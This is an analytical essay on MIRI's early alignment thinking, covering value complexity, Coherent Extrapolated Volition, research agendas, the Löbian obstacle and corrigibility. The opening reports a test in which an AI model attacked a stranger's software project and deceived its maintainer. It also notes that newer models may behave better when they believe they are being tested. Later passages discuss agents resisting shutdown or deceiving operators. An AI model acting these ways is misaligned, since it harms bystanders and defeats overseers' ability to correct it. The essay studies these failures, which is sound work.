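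*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examines another case from July. During one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic noted in its own assessment that month that the test ran with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Here too the model apparently acted against a bystander to complete its task, which is closer to the indifference MIRI feared than to hostility.

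When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, because a model can give the right moral answer in conversation and still act against it during a task. It also weakens Yudkowsky's 2001 hope, since understanding that an action is wrong was not enough to prevent it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when they believe the situation is real.

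## Why did they think human values had to be specified in advance?

The institute's writers thought that nobody could repair a superintelligence's values the way engineers usually repair a machine, by using it and then fixing what goes wrong. An agent that maximises a utility function has a reason to stop people from changing that function, and if its abilities grow within weeks or hours, its makers have little time to act before it can stop them. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, therefore discussed a plan to make the AI want what people want before it outgrows their control. They thought this might be the only lasting solution, but that human values would be very hard to specify.

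Testing the AI while it is weak would not help much. A weak AI that wants to see smiles has to please its programmers to get them, so it behaves just like an AI that cares about its programmers. An AI that willingly accepted correction would ease the problem, and MIRI later tried to describe one. Otherwise, the AI would probably keep the first values it was given.

### The outcome pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a device called an *outcome pump*, which has no mind and doesn't understand English. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, and the user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. If a fair coin triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time when it lands heads and 1 per cent when it lands tails, the odds of ending up with tails are 99 to 1.

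Suppose your mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. You show the pump her photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If you had ruled out explosions, she would have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The pump also has a regret button, but it makes any future in which you press that button extremely unlikely, so a burning beam falls on you before you can reach it.

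People fail to foresee such results because they never consider plans they would hate. Yudkowsky gives an example from biology, in which a group of researchers expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the animals became cannibals.

Patching the wish further would not help, because you care about much more than how far your mother is from the building. You also care about her health and state of mind, and would rather the family dog did not die in the rescue. You might or might not accept the death of a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

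### How long is a description of human values?

MIRI's complexity thesis was that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that specifies them is long. Its length is finite, because a brain is finite. By comparison, a million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. So do the first million digits of pi, although they look random. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no such shortcut, and the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the record itself.

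This goes beyond orthogonality. Arbital's *Complexity of value* explains that if goodness were about as simple to encode as a goal of making diamonds, a good AI might be easy to build even if paperclip maximisers were possible.

Muehlhauser and Helm tested short descriptions of human values by imagining a "Golem Genie" that enforces one moral theory throughout the universe forever. If the theory is to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating one pleasant experience. If it is to minimise human suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone. If it is to satisfy human desires, the genie may rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. These cases are good evidence that no familiar theory captures everything people want, but weaker evidence that no short theory could. Facts that look complicated sometimes follow from a short law, as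 tables of planetary positions did from Newton's.

### What happens if one value is missing?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argued that some gaps would be disastrous even in a long description of human values. A mind that lacked only the dislike of repetition might replay one experience for ever, like the aliens in MIRI's 2013 post. A mind that valued human feelings, but did not care whether they matched reality, might feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that valued everything except experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether this was possible.

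Yudkowsky did not think that every intelligent mind would get bored, though he expected some readers to say so. An agent with a fixed goal has reason to explore only while exploring helps it achieve that goal. Someone choosing restaurants for the next thousand evenings, who cared only about the quality of the food, would try a few dozen and then return to the best one every night. People, by contrast, want novelty for its own sake, and he thought evolution could easily have produced minds that did not. He did not object to a future full of beings whose lives he could never understand, but he expected a future without human values to be dull.

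MIRI compared human values to a phone number, where one wrong digit reaches a stranger. The comparison assumes that leaving out one value ruins the outcome, but whether it does depends on how the values combine. Suppose that ten things matter equally and an AI divides 100 units of resources among them. The value of each is the square root of the resources it gets, so each extra unit adds less. If the total is the sum of the ten values, giving ten units to each produces 31.6. An AI that ignores one and gives the other nine 11.1 units each produces 30, which is 95 per cent of the best result. But if the total is the ten values multiplied together, ignoring one reduces the total to zero.

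A future without consciousness would plausibly have little value, since nothing else seems worth much if nobody experiences it, whereas a future without a sense of humour seems to lose only part of its value. *Value is Fragile* is consistent with this, because Yudkowsky claimed only that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, not that this is true of every value. *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most likely candidates. The thesis is therefore more plausible for a few central values than for a goal system that is "90 per cent right" in some general sense, though designers would still have to know which values are central.

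### Smiling faces

If people cannot write their values down, a machine might learn them from examples. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. In 2003 Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 mailing list that a superintelligence could satisfy this motive by making vast numbers of tiny mannequins. In his later version of the example, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

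In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), answered that the AI would see the difference but might still count both as smiles. With three black-and-white pixels, there are 8 possible images and 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels five of the images, 8 ways of sorting them still agree with every label. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so the number of possible images is 2 to the power of 65,536, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 to the power of that number. The labels alone are not enough to determine which one is right, so the result also depends on how the learner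 generalises, and it may not generalise as its teacher would.

This answers Hibbard, but the same counting argument would suggest that machines could never learn to recognise cats. They can, because their ways of generalising turned out to suit many human categories. The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a similar point, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He noted that machines learn to recognise faces and fly helicopters although nobody can state exactly how to do either, and asked why human preferences should be different.

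A superintelligence would create situations unlike any in its training. Yudkowsky pointed out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine when to switch off life support, because life support did not exist then. He added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would be a terrible goal, since an AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

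The institute's alternative, indirect normativity, was to tell the AI how to find out what people value. An instruction can be much shorter than the information it refers to. "Do what is written in Fred's diary" is seven words, however long the diary is. Similarly, a procedure for working out human values from evidence could be much shorter than a description of the values themselves, so indirect normativity seemed a promising way to deal with their complexity.

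Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), starts from the difference between a decision and a *volition*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A. His volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI running CEV would model people's minds and work out what they would want under four changes:

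1. They know more, as when Fred learns what is in the boxes.
2. They think faster, or for longer, and notice better ways to get what they want.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include killing Steve.
4. They have "grown up farther together", so the AI also models how they would influence one another.

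The AI would then look for where people's wishes agree. It would consider how strong and settled those wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thought the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

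The AI would use three quantities to judge how far to trust its results. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, *muddle* is how much those wishes contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard they would be to explain to the person today. If the results were too chaotic, an AI early in its development should call a programmer or shut itself down.

Finally, CEV would replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured a different procedure, and stop if they favoured no AI at all. Yudkowsky therefore called it an *initial dynamic*, a way of finding out what people want next. The institute also wanted to leave room for moral progress. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

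### Whose volition?

Critics asked why the AI should consult everyone. Yudkowsky answered by imagining careful al-Qaeda programmers who want advice that would also stop an American atheist from ruining the future if he followed it. They cannot expect him to follow the Qur'an, so the best they can ask is that he include all of humanity and let people's views mature. Yudkowsky decided to follow that advice himself. This is a good argument against favouring one's own side, but somebody still has to choose the starting population. Yudkowsky chose living humans and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees.

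There is also no guarantee that people would agree, or agree on something decent. Yudkowsky admitted that 80 per cent of humanity might turn out to be selfish and vote to exclude the kinder 20 per cent, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. When a questioner on the project's wiki objected that some rights should not depend on a majority, Yudkowsky replied that programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

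Yudkowsky considered a safeguard called the Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good future might horrify the judge, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800. If the judge said no, the programmers could try again, but Yudkowsky would have allowed them only about three attempts in all. Choosing among three outcomes would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future.

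Giving every individual their own wish would avoid a tyranny of the majority, but Yudkowsky wanted to start with a collective procedure because people could undo that choice. They could later use the procedure to give everyone separate wishes, whereas a system of separate wishes could never change the rules for how those wishes interact.

Nobody knew how to compute CEV. Predicting a person in enough detail might require a simulation that was itself a person. Yudkowsky hoped that rougher predictions would do, such as 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something. He accepted that different reasonable versions of CEV might settle on different results, each acceptable by the standards of the version that produced it, so the answer might depend on where the procedure started. He declared parts of the essay obsolete before he released it. He thought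 arguments about what CEV would produce were so distracting that he asked SL4 members to donate to the institute before starting one, from $10 for 48 hours of argument to $1,000 for a free pass until the Singularity.

### Understanding and caring

By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should now expect it to be easier to give an AI good goals. His argument was about *value identification*, the problem of producing a usable function that measures how good any outcome is. MIRI had described this as hard, and Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to doing it about as well as an ordinary person, since someone could describe an outcome to the model and ask whether it was good. He did not claim that MIRI's researchers had thought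 a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI, had maintained that the main difficulty was making an AI *care* about human values. Barnett quotes Soares recalling that people had always expected an AI to be able to read Wikipedia and work out what humans value. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language skills so early. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay, insisting that the essay was about how much information an AI's goals must contain, not about what a superintelligence could understand.

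The writings of the period partly support both sides. MIRI is right that it never assumed an AI that understood human values would also care about them. Its technical agenda explains that an AI clever enough to work out its makers' intentions might still not share them, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. In a 2008 discussion with Shane Legg, Yudkowsky said that an unfriendly AI would model people's moral reasoning accurately in order to manipulate them.

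But Yudkowsky also wrote in 2008 that only a novice thinks the problem is forcing an AI to obey, and that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". Muehlhauser and Helm assumed that a superintelligence, like their genie, would act only on precise specifications. In a 2017 talk, Soares used as an example the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett is therefore right that MIRI had treated describing human values as a serious problem in itself.

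The two positions fit together if the early writers expected an AI to understand human values only once it was too powerful to change. There is some evidence that they did. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Language models instead learned to understand such sentences while developers could still retrain them. This is a reason to be more hopeful than the institute was, and it means nobody has to write out human values by hand.

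GPT-4's judgement may still not be a safe goal for a powerful optimiser. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. An AI that searches a billion harmful plans will find about a thousand that the judge approves, and it may choose one of them because it scores so well. Barnett thought it unfair to demand better than human judgement, since the essay on wishes refers to the judgements "you would make". But the essay also warns about plans that no human would think of, and a human-level judge is most likely to get those wrong.

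This problem is less pressing for systems that do not search relentlessly for the highest score. A year later, Barnett restated his main point in these terms. He recalled that around 2015, people on LessWrong expected programmers to give an AI an exact goal that it would pursue to the letter, whereas language models usually act on what the user intended.

### Values in ordinary language

In 2004 Yudkowsky mocked people who wanted to give an AI "Four Great Moral Principles". He thought such principles make sense only to a listener who already has human emotions and can fill in what the principles leave out. Developers now do something close to what he mocked, and it works better than he expected because language models have learned from human writing much of what such principles leave out.

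OpenAI's Model Spec describes in plain language how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes values in the same way and gives reasons for them. Both companies can revise these documents and retrain their models, so neither has had to get everything right on the first attempt.

The evidence that models follow such documents is mixed. As Barnett observed, language models usually act on what the user meant, which is a modest version of giving Fred the box with the diamond. But most everyday requests are an easy test, because they give a model little reason to go against its developer's values.

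Claude Mythos 5 failed a harder test when it attacked a stranger's software project during the UK institute's evaluation. The model could often say that such an attack would be harmful, so a better description of human values would probably not have prevented it. This supports MIRI's distinction between understanding human values and caring about them.

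## Why did the institute turn to mathematics?

MIRI chose mathematics in early 2013, after three months of planning with advice from more than twenty outsiders, and several of its reasons had little to do with AI. Someone who accepted the whole case for AI risk could instead have campaigned for regulation, studied how a takeoff would unfold, or experimented on the learning systems of the time.

### The strategy of April 2013

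MIRI (2013) said in its strategy for the year that it was cutting back on public outreach because it was not sure that more outreach would achieve much. It also said that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge were doing the same job with the prestige of famous universities.

MIRI had done several kinds of research. It had explained existing arguments, studied strategy (how AI might develop and what anyone could do about it), and worked on Friendly AI itself. It divided Friendly AI into philosophy problems, which nobody yet knew how to state precisely, and mathematics problems, which could already be stated precisely. Working out what people would want if they knew more, for example, was a philosophy problem. MIRI hoped to turn such problems into mathematics eventually, as Claude Shannon had done in 1948 when he made the vague idea of information measurable.

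The institute put mathematics first partly because good work on strategy or philosophy was hard to commission. Few people had the background, and nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. Strategy papers also relied on premises that many academics rejected, such as orthogonality and the fragility of value. A mathematician could set those premises aside and work on a clearly stated problem because it was interesting. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers read and commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

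These were sensible reasons for a small organisation with little academic support, but they were mostly about recruitment. They favoured working on the parts of the problem that MIRI could already state precisely, even if vaguer parts mattered more.

The work began in workshops. Four people attended the first, in November 2012, and developed a new way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The second, with twelve people, was under way when MIRI published its strategy. MIRI planned more workshops of four to eight people, each costing about $5,000. It preferred workshops to hiring because they were a cheap way to learn which people and formats produced results.

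### Two sets of reasons

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, who had severely criticised the institute the year before, met its two leaders, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, to discuss its strategy. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist there who now runs Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript, which shows that the two leaders had turned to mathematics for different reasons.

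Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that he didn't expect it to start, so MIRI should do the work itself. He had little hope that it would help to hand some useful results to a careless project thirty years later, when that project was about to destroy the world. He thought safety had to shape an AI's design from the beginning.

Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would make technical progress, but said he relied less on any single reason. He thought technical problems attracted smarter people than strategy did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too. He was already inviting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He also expected that only trying to build a Friendly AI would teach him some things about strategy, such as how much harder it was to build than a dangerous one. So even if the theorems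 turned out to be useless, his plan might still partly succeed, because MIRI would have gathered people who could think about strategy.

MIRI also chose its problems partly for practical reasons. Its best-known problem was the Löbian obstacle, a logical difficulty that stops an agent from proving it can trust a successor with the same proof system. Yudkowsky valued the problem because it was "crisp", and so gave other people a way to start working on how a system can reason about itself. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered the obstacle a real barrier to building safe AI, but Yudkowsky said it might have a simple solution or never arise in the AI that people actually built.

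Steinhardt was much more excited about another question, which was how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn somebody else's utility function. Yudkowsky had plenty of problems like that, but none as well defined. In the summary MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Steinhardt and Amodei argue that a plain-English description would be enough, because academics know how to make a problem precise once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought too few people could do this for MIRI to rely on them, and that MIRI would have to get a problem 50 or 80 per cent solved before anyone else could take it up.

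### Proofs and barrels

Steinhardt also doubted that logic was the right tool, because he thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted statistical guarantees, but only when their assumptions held. If someone draws 1,000 good items from a well-mixed barrel, the next is very unlikely to be bad. But an AI that becomes superintelligent has options that none of its tests included, so its behaviour is no longer a draw from the same barrel.

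Self-modification makes this worse. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one rewrite in a billion goes wrong, a tester needs about three billion rewrites without a failure. Even at that error rate, an AI that rewrote itself a billion times could still easily corrupt its goals. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something like a proof at the core of the process. The proofs would cover only how the AI reasoned about changes to itself. It would use probabilities to reason about the outside world, which he thought logic described badly.

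Another exchange shows how much depended on the assumption that AI would be an optimising agent. Yudkowsky described an AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible, and asked how to stop it from interfering with its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a computer that halts whenever a certain input changes from 0 to 1. Yudkowsky said this was a property of the machine the AI ran on, and that the AI would build another machine without that property. Steinhardt worried that the phrase "rational agent" assumed too much about future AI, and Yudkowsky replied that the assumptions were very mainstream. Steinhardt's answer is good enough for an ordinary program, and the problem is hard only if the program can foresee the shutdown and plan around it.

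Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was so hard that people would need better AI to help them solve it. He favoured a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI" over pure theory. Yudkowsky feared that once such tools existed, there might be no time left to use them. That fear is reasonable if a takeoff is sudden, but if AI improves over several years, researchers can study weaker systems along the way.

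### The agenda of December 2014

MIRI set out its programme on 23 December 2014, with six supporting papers that MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Each question became one part of the agenda, and each problem is urgent only under certain assumptions:

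| Part | Problem | What someone has to work out | Why it would be urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable agent designs | Realistic world-models | How an AI can learn about a world it is part of, and find in it the things its goal refers to | The AI is an optimising agent with goals about the world |
| | Decision theory | What makes one action the best available | The AI chooses its own actions, beyond human oversight |
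| | Logical uncertainty | How to reason without time to work out everything that follows from what one knows | People have to trust reasoning they cannot check |
| | Vingean reflection | How to trust a successor more intelligent than oneself | The AI rewrites itself or designs its successor |
| Error-tolerant designs | Corrigibility | How to make an AI accept correction | Instrumental convergence gives it a reason to resist |
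| Value specification | Value learning | How an AI can learn what people value | Intelligence does not bring good values, and human values are complex |

The problem of decision theory appears when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If the agent treats the copy's move as fixed, defecting always earns one more point than cooperating. But the copy will do whatever the agent does, so the agent gets 2 points by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. The agent needs a way to work out what would happen if it chose differently, including what its copy would do.

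Logical uncertainty differs from ordinary ignorance in that the reasoner has the relevant facts but does not know what follows from them. Someone can know every part of a complicated machine and still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out, because working it out would take too long. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out such consequences.

Vingean reflection is named after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind cleverer than one's own. An AI designing a better AI cannot check every decision its successor will make, because if it could, the successor would not be cleverer. It has to trust the successor on more general grounds. This problem matters far less if human engineers design and test each new system. Corrigibility, by contrast, would matter even if no AI ever rewrote itself, because an agent with a fixed goal could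 still have a reason to resist its programmers.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

MIRI's researchers found problems to work on by asking what they would still be unable to do if the task were much easier, for example if they had unlimited computing power. Soares defended this method in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He began with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves. Soares concluded that the designers of a superintelligence would need both to test it and to understand why it worked.

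He then imagined a computer the size of Jupiter with one simple goal, to fill the universe with diamond. Researchers already knew how to use unlimited computing power to get high scores from an indestructible box. They could run a limited version of AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which would treat programs as theories of how the box works. But if the box can be broken, the best plan may be to open it and change the score.

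No box gives out a score for diamond, so the computer has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. But, as Yudkowsky had told Karnofsky, nobody can tell what the parts of AIXI's programs represent. Even if those parts were labelled, the computer would have to keep track of diamond after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. More computing power does not help with any of this, so solving these problems must require a new idea.

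Soares's favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. In 1950 Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could finish that search, but the idea of searching a tree of moves made practical chess programs possible.

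A reader commenting on *MIRI's Approach* objected that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder. A machine that can look far into the future needs a goal that makes sense in whatever strange worlds it finds there, while a weaker machine that plans a week ahead may manage with a simpler goal. This is a good objection. Studying the unlimited case can lead to new ideas, but it does not show that a practical system needs them.

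### Work that nobody could leave to AI

MIRI also used four tests to choose its problems, listed in a later version of the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). A problem had to allow immediate progress, be neglected by other researchers, help with safe AI more than with AI in general, and be unsafe to leave to AI systems. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification (proving that software does what it should) "absolutely crucial" but left it out because plenty of people were already working on it.

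The last test was whether a problem could be left to an AI that improves itself. Such an AI would have its own reasons to improve its vision, so people can leave much of computer vision to it. They cannot safely ask an AI that wants to deceive them to design one that doesn't. They also need to understand a task before they can delegate it. For example, someone who had never heard of probability theory couldn't ask a machine for faster approximations to it, only for "good ways" to change one's mind.

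MIRI's agenda therefore reflected its abilities and what others were neglecting, as well as its fears. Soares wrote that safe AI would also require developers to resist the temptation to cut corners. He called this work important but said MIRI did not focus on it.

### Can theory come before the machine?

Readers objected as soon as the agenda appeared. One doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI, and thought safety and ability would have to develop together. He had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Another pointed out that engineers knew the basic physics of bridges and aircraft but still needed experiments, because real materials and airflow were too complicated to calculate from first principles. He added that humans are intelligent without having general solutions to any of the agenda's problems.

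Soares agreed that a prototype would be immensely valuable, but nobody had one, and he thought it unwise to wait. He thought existing systems were too far from general AI for practical work on them to have much chance of mattering later. He accepted that people might reach general intelligence as evolution had, by adding one mechanism after another until something worked, but he thought a system built that way was much more likely to be dangerous. The agenda allows that the research it proposes might prove irrelevant, but argues that starting early is still wiser than trying to produce all the theory at the last minute.

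This is a good reason for somebody to start on theory early, since a few wasted years of research would be a small loss compared with a catastrophe, but it is a weaker reason to choose these particular problems. Soares's judgement that researchers could learn little from existing systems was a prediction about how people would eventually build general AI, and neural networks were already improving quickly when he made it.

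### Half the effort

In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* announced a second research agenda, by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, which would take up about half of the researchers' time. It was meant for a future in which advanced AI arrived fairly soon and developed fairly directly from machine learning. The 2014 agenda, which made no such assumption, was renamed "agent foundations" and got the other half. Soares attributed the split to new researchers who had their own views of the problem, and denied that MIRI had changed its strategy.

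Three of the eight new problems were about keeping people involved, for example by training a system to notice when its experience does not settle a question and then ask a person. The other five were about making a system safer when nobody is supervising it. If a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has never learned whether cats are food, it could ask its owner, as in the first group, or assume that they are not, as in the second. Another problem in the second group was how to build a system that stops once it has done a job well enough, instead of using ever more resources to do it perfectly.

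One of the eight problems was an old concern, how to remove an AI's incentives to deceive its operators and compete for resources, but researchers could now look for answers in systems that learn from data. Amodei, by then at Google Brain, had just helped to write a rival agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which went further in that direction. According to MIRI, its own agent foundations work started with the long-term problems that people understood least, while *Concrete Problems* started with those that researchers could already study in existing machines.

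## What did the mathematical research find?

MIRI's best-known problem grew out of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In 2013, Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff worked out what the theorem meant for self-improving AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent *tiles* if it builds successors that share its important properties and build similar successors in turn, the way one tile repeats across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot, in general, approve even a copy of itself.

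### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent has a goal and a formal system *T*, which is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them. The agent takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action serves the goal. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will act only when it has such a proof. To approve the successor, the agent then needs only to infer "this action serves the goal" from "*T* proves that this action serves the goal".

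People take this step whenever they rely on a theorem without reading its proof. Löb showed that *T* cannot take it in general. Write □*P* for "there is a proof of *P* in *T*". His theorem is that

if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

Let *P* be the statement that a certain bridge is safe. If *T* proves "if there is a proof in *T* that the bridge is safe, then the bridge is safe", then *T* also proves that the bridge is safe, without any information about the bridge. If *T* proved such a conditional for every bridge, it would prove every bridge safe, including any that it could also prove unsafe. So a consistent *T* can prove "if there is a proof of this statement in *T*, then the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove.

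The argument uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "if there is a proof of *S* in *T*, then *P*".

1. Suppose *T* proves *S*. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *T* also proves that it proves *S*, and combining this with *S* gives *P*. *T* can follow this reasoning too, so it proves □*S* → □*P*.
2. Now suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Then it also proves □*S* → *P*.
3. But □*S* → *P* is exactly what *S* says, so *T* has proved *S*.
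4. By step 1, *T* therefore proves *P*.

An obvious repair is to add the missing assumption as an axiom. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₁ can approve a successor that uses *T*, but not one that also uses *T*₁. An agent that wants a hundred generations of successors therefore has to start with *T*₁₀₀, build a successor that uses *T*₉₉, and so on down. The hundredth successor uses plain *T* and cannot approve another that uses *T*. Starting with an infinitely strong system lets the agent choose how long the sequence will be, but the sequence still ends. MIRI wanted an agent that could improve itself through a billion rewrites and keep its goals, but in this scheme every rewrite produces a weaker reasoner.

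### Ways round it

Several of the first workarounds let an agent trust its successor too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. It reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits until tomorrow. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and the button never gets pressed. Benja Fallenstein and Soares described this *procrastination paradox* in 2014. They found that simple designs tended either to reject obviously safe rewrites or to put off acting for ever.

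*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a different way around the problem: let the successor think but not act. The original agent then only has to accept particular judgements as they arrive, rather than endorse every judgement the successor might make. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean barring it from changing some of its code. That is a serious limitation, because a seed AI was supposed to be able to redesign all of itself.

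The most surprising result came from the workshop of November 2012. Yudkowsky recalled in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that Paul Christiano arrived with the main idea, and that the two of them developed it with Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. The theorem shows that a consistent and sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence is false".

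Christiano and his colleagues replaced truth with probability. They wanted a system that assigns a probability P to every sentence, including sentences about P itself, and that obeys this rule for any fractions *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(*φ*) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(*φ*) < *b*") = 1.

If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two bounds, the system is certain that it does. Now take the sentence *L*, "the probability of this sentence is below 0.5". If P(*L*) were 0.3, the system would be certain that P(*L*) lay between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore that *L* was true, so P(*L*) would have to be 1. If P(*L*) were 0.7, the system would be certain that *L* was false, so P(*L*) would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. The system can then be certain that P(*L*) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it gives even odds on whether P(*L*) is below 0.5. It avoids the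 paradox because it can be certain of its own probabilities to any precision short of exact.

This result about self-reference is elegant but less useful for building an agent. The proof shows that such probabilities exist but not how to compute them. Fallenstein later showed that an agent using this logic could also procrastinate.

How much the obstacle matters for AI depends on whether powerful systems will need this kind of proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) suggests that the problem is broader than MIRI's example. It derives the same difficulty in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists and philosophers use, once sentences can refer to themselves, and it proposes two logics that avoid it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), however, points out that AI's recent successes came after researchers had moved from logic to statistical learning.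 Programmers also prove useful facts about particular programs every day, although no method can do so for all programs. In 2013, a contributor to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, granted that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that this work brought Friendly AI closer, but argued that researchers learn more from a problem on which proofs either succeed or fail than from verbal argument.

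### The shutdown button

MIRI also studied corrigibility, or how to get an AI to accept correction, in work that did not involve Löb's theorem. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that lets its programmers change it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds only successors that do the same.

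"Corrigibility" (2015) rejects two simple ways of getting an AI to accept correction. The first is to penalise deception, which the paper compares to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. The agent would still search for ways to mislead its programmers that did not fit the definition of deception. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it would learn from people. But such an agent, if told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, might study which drugs work best and then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

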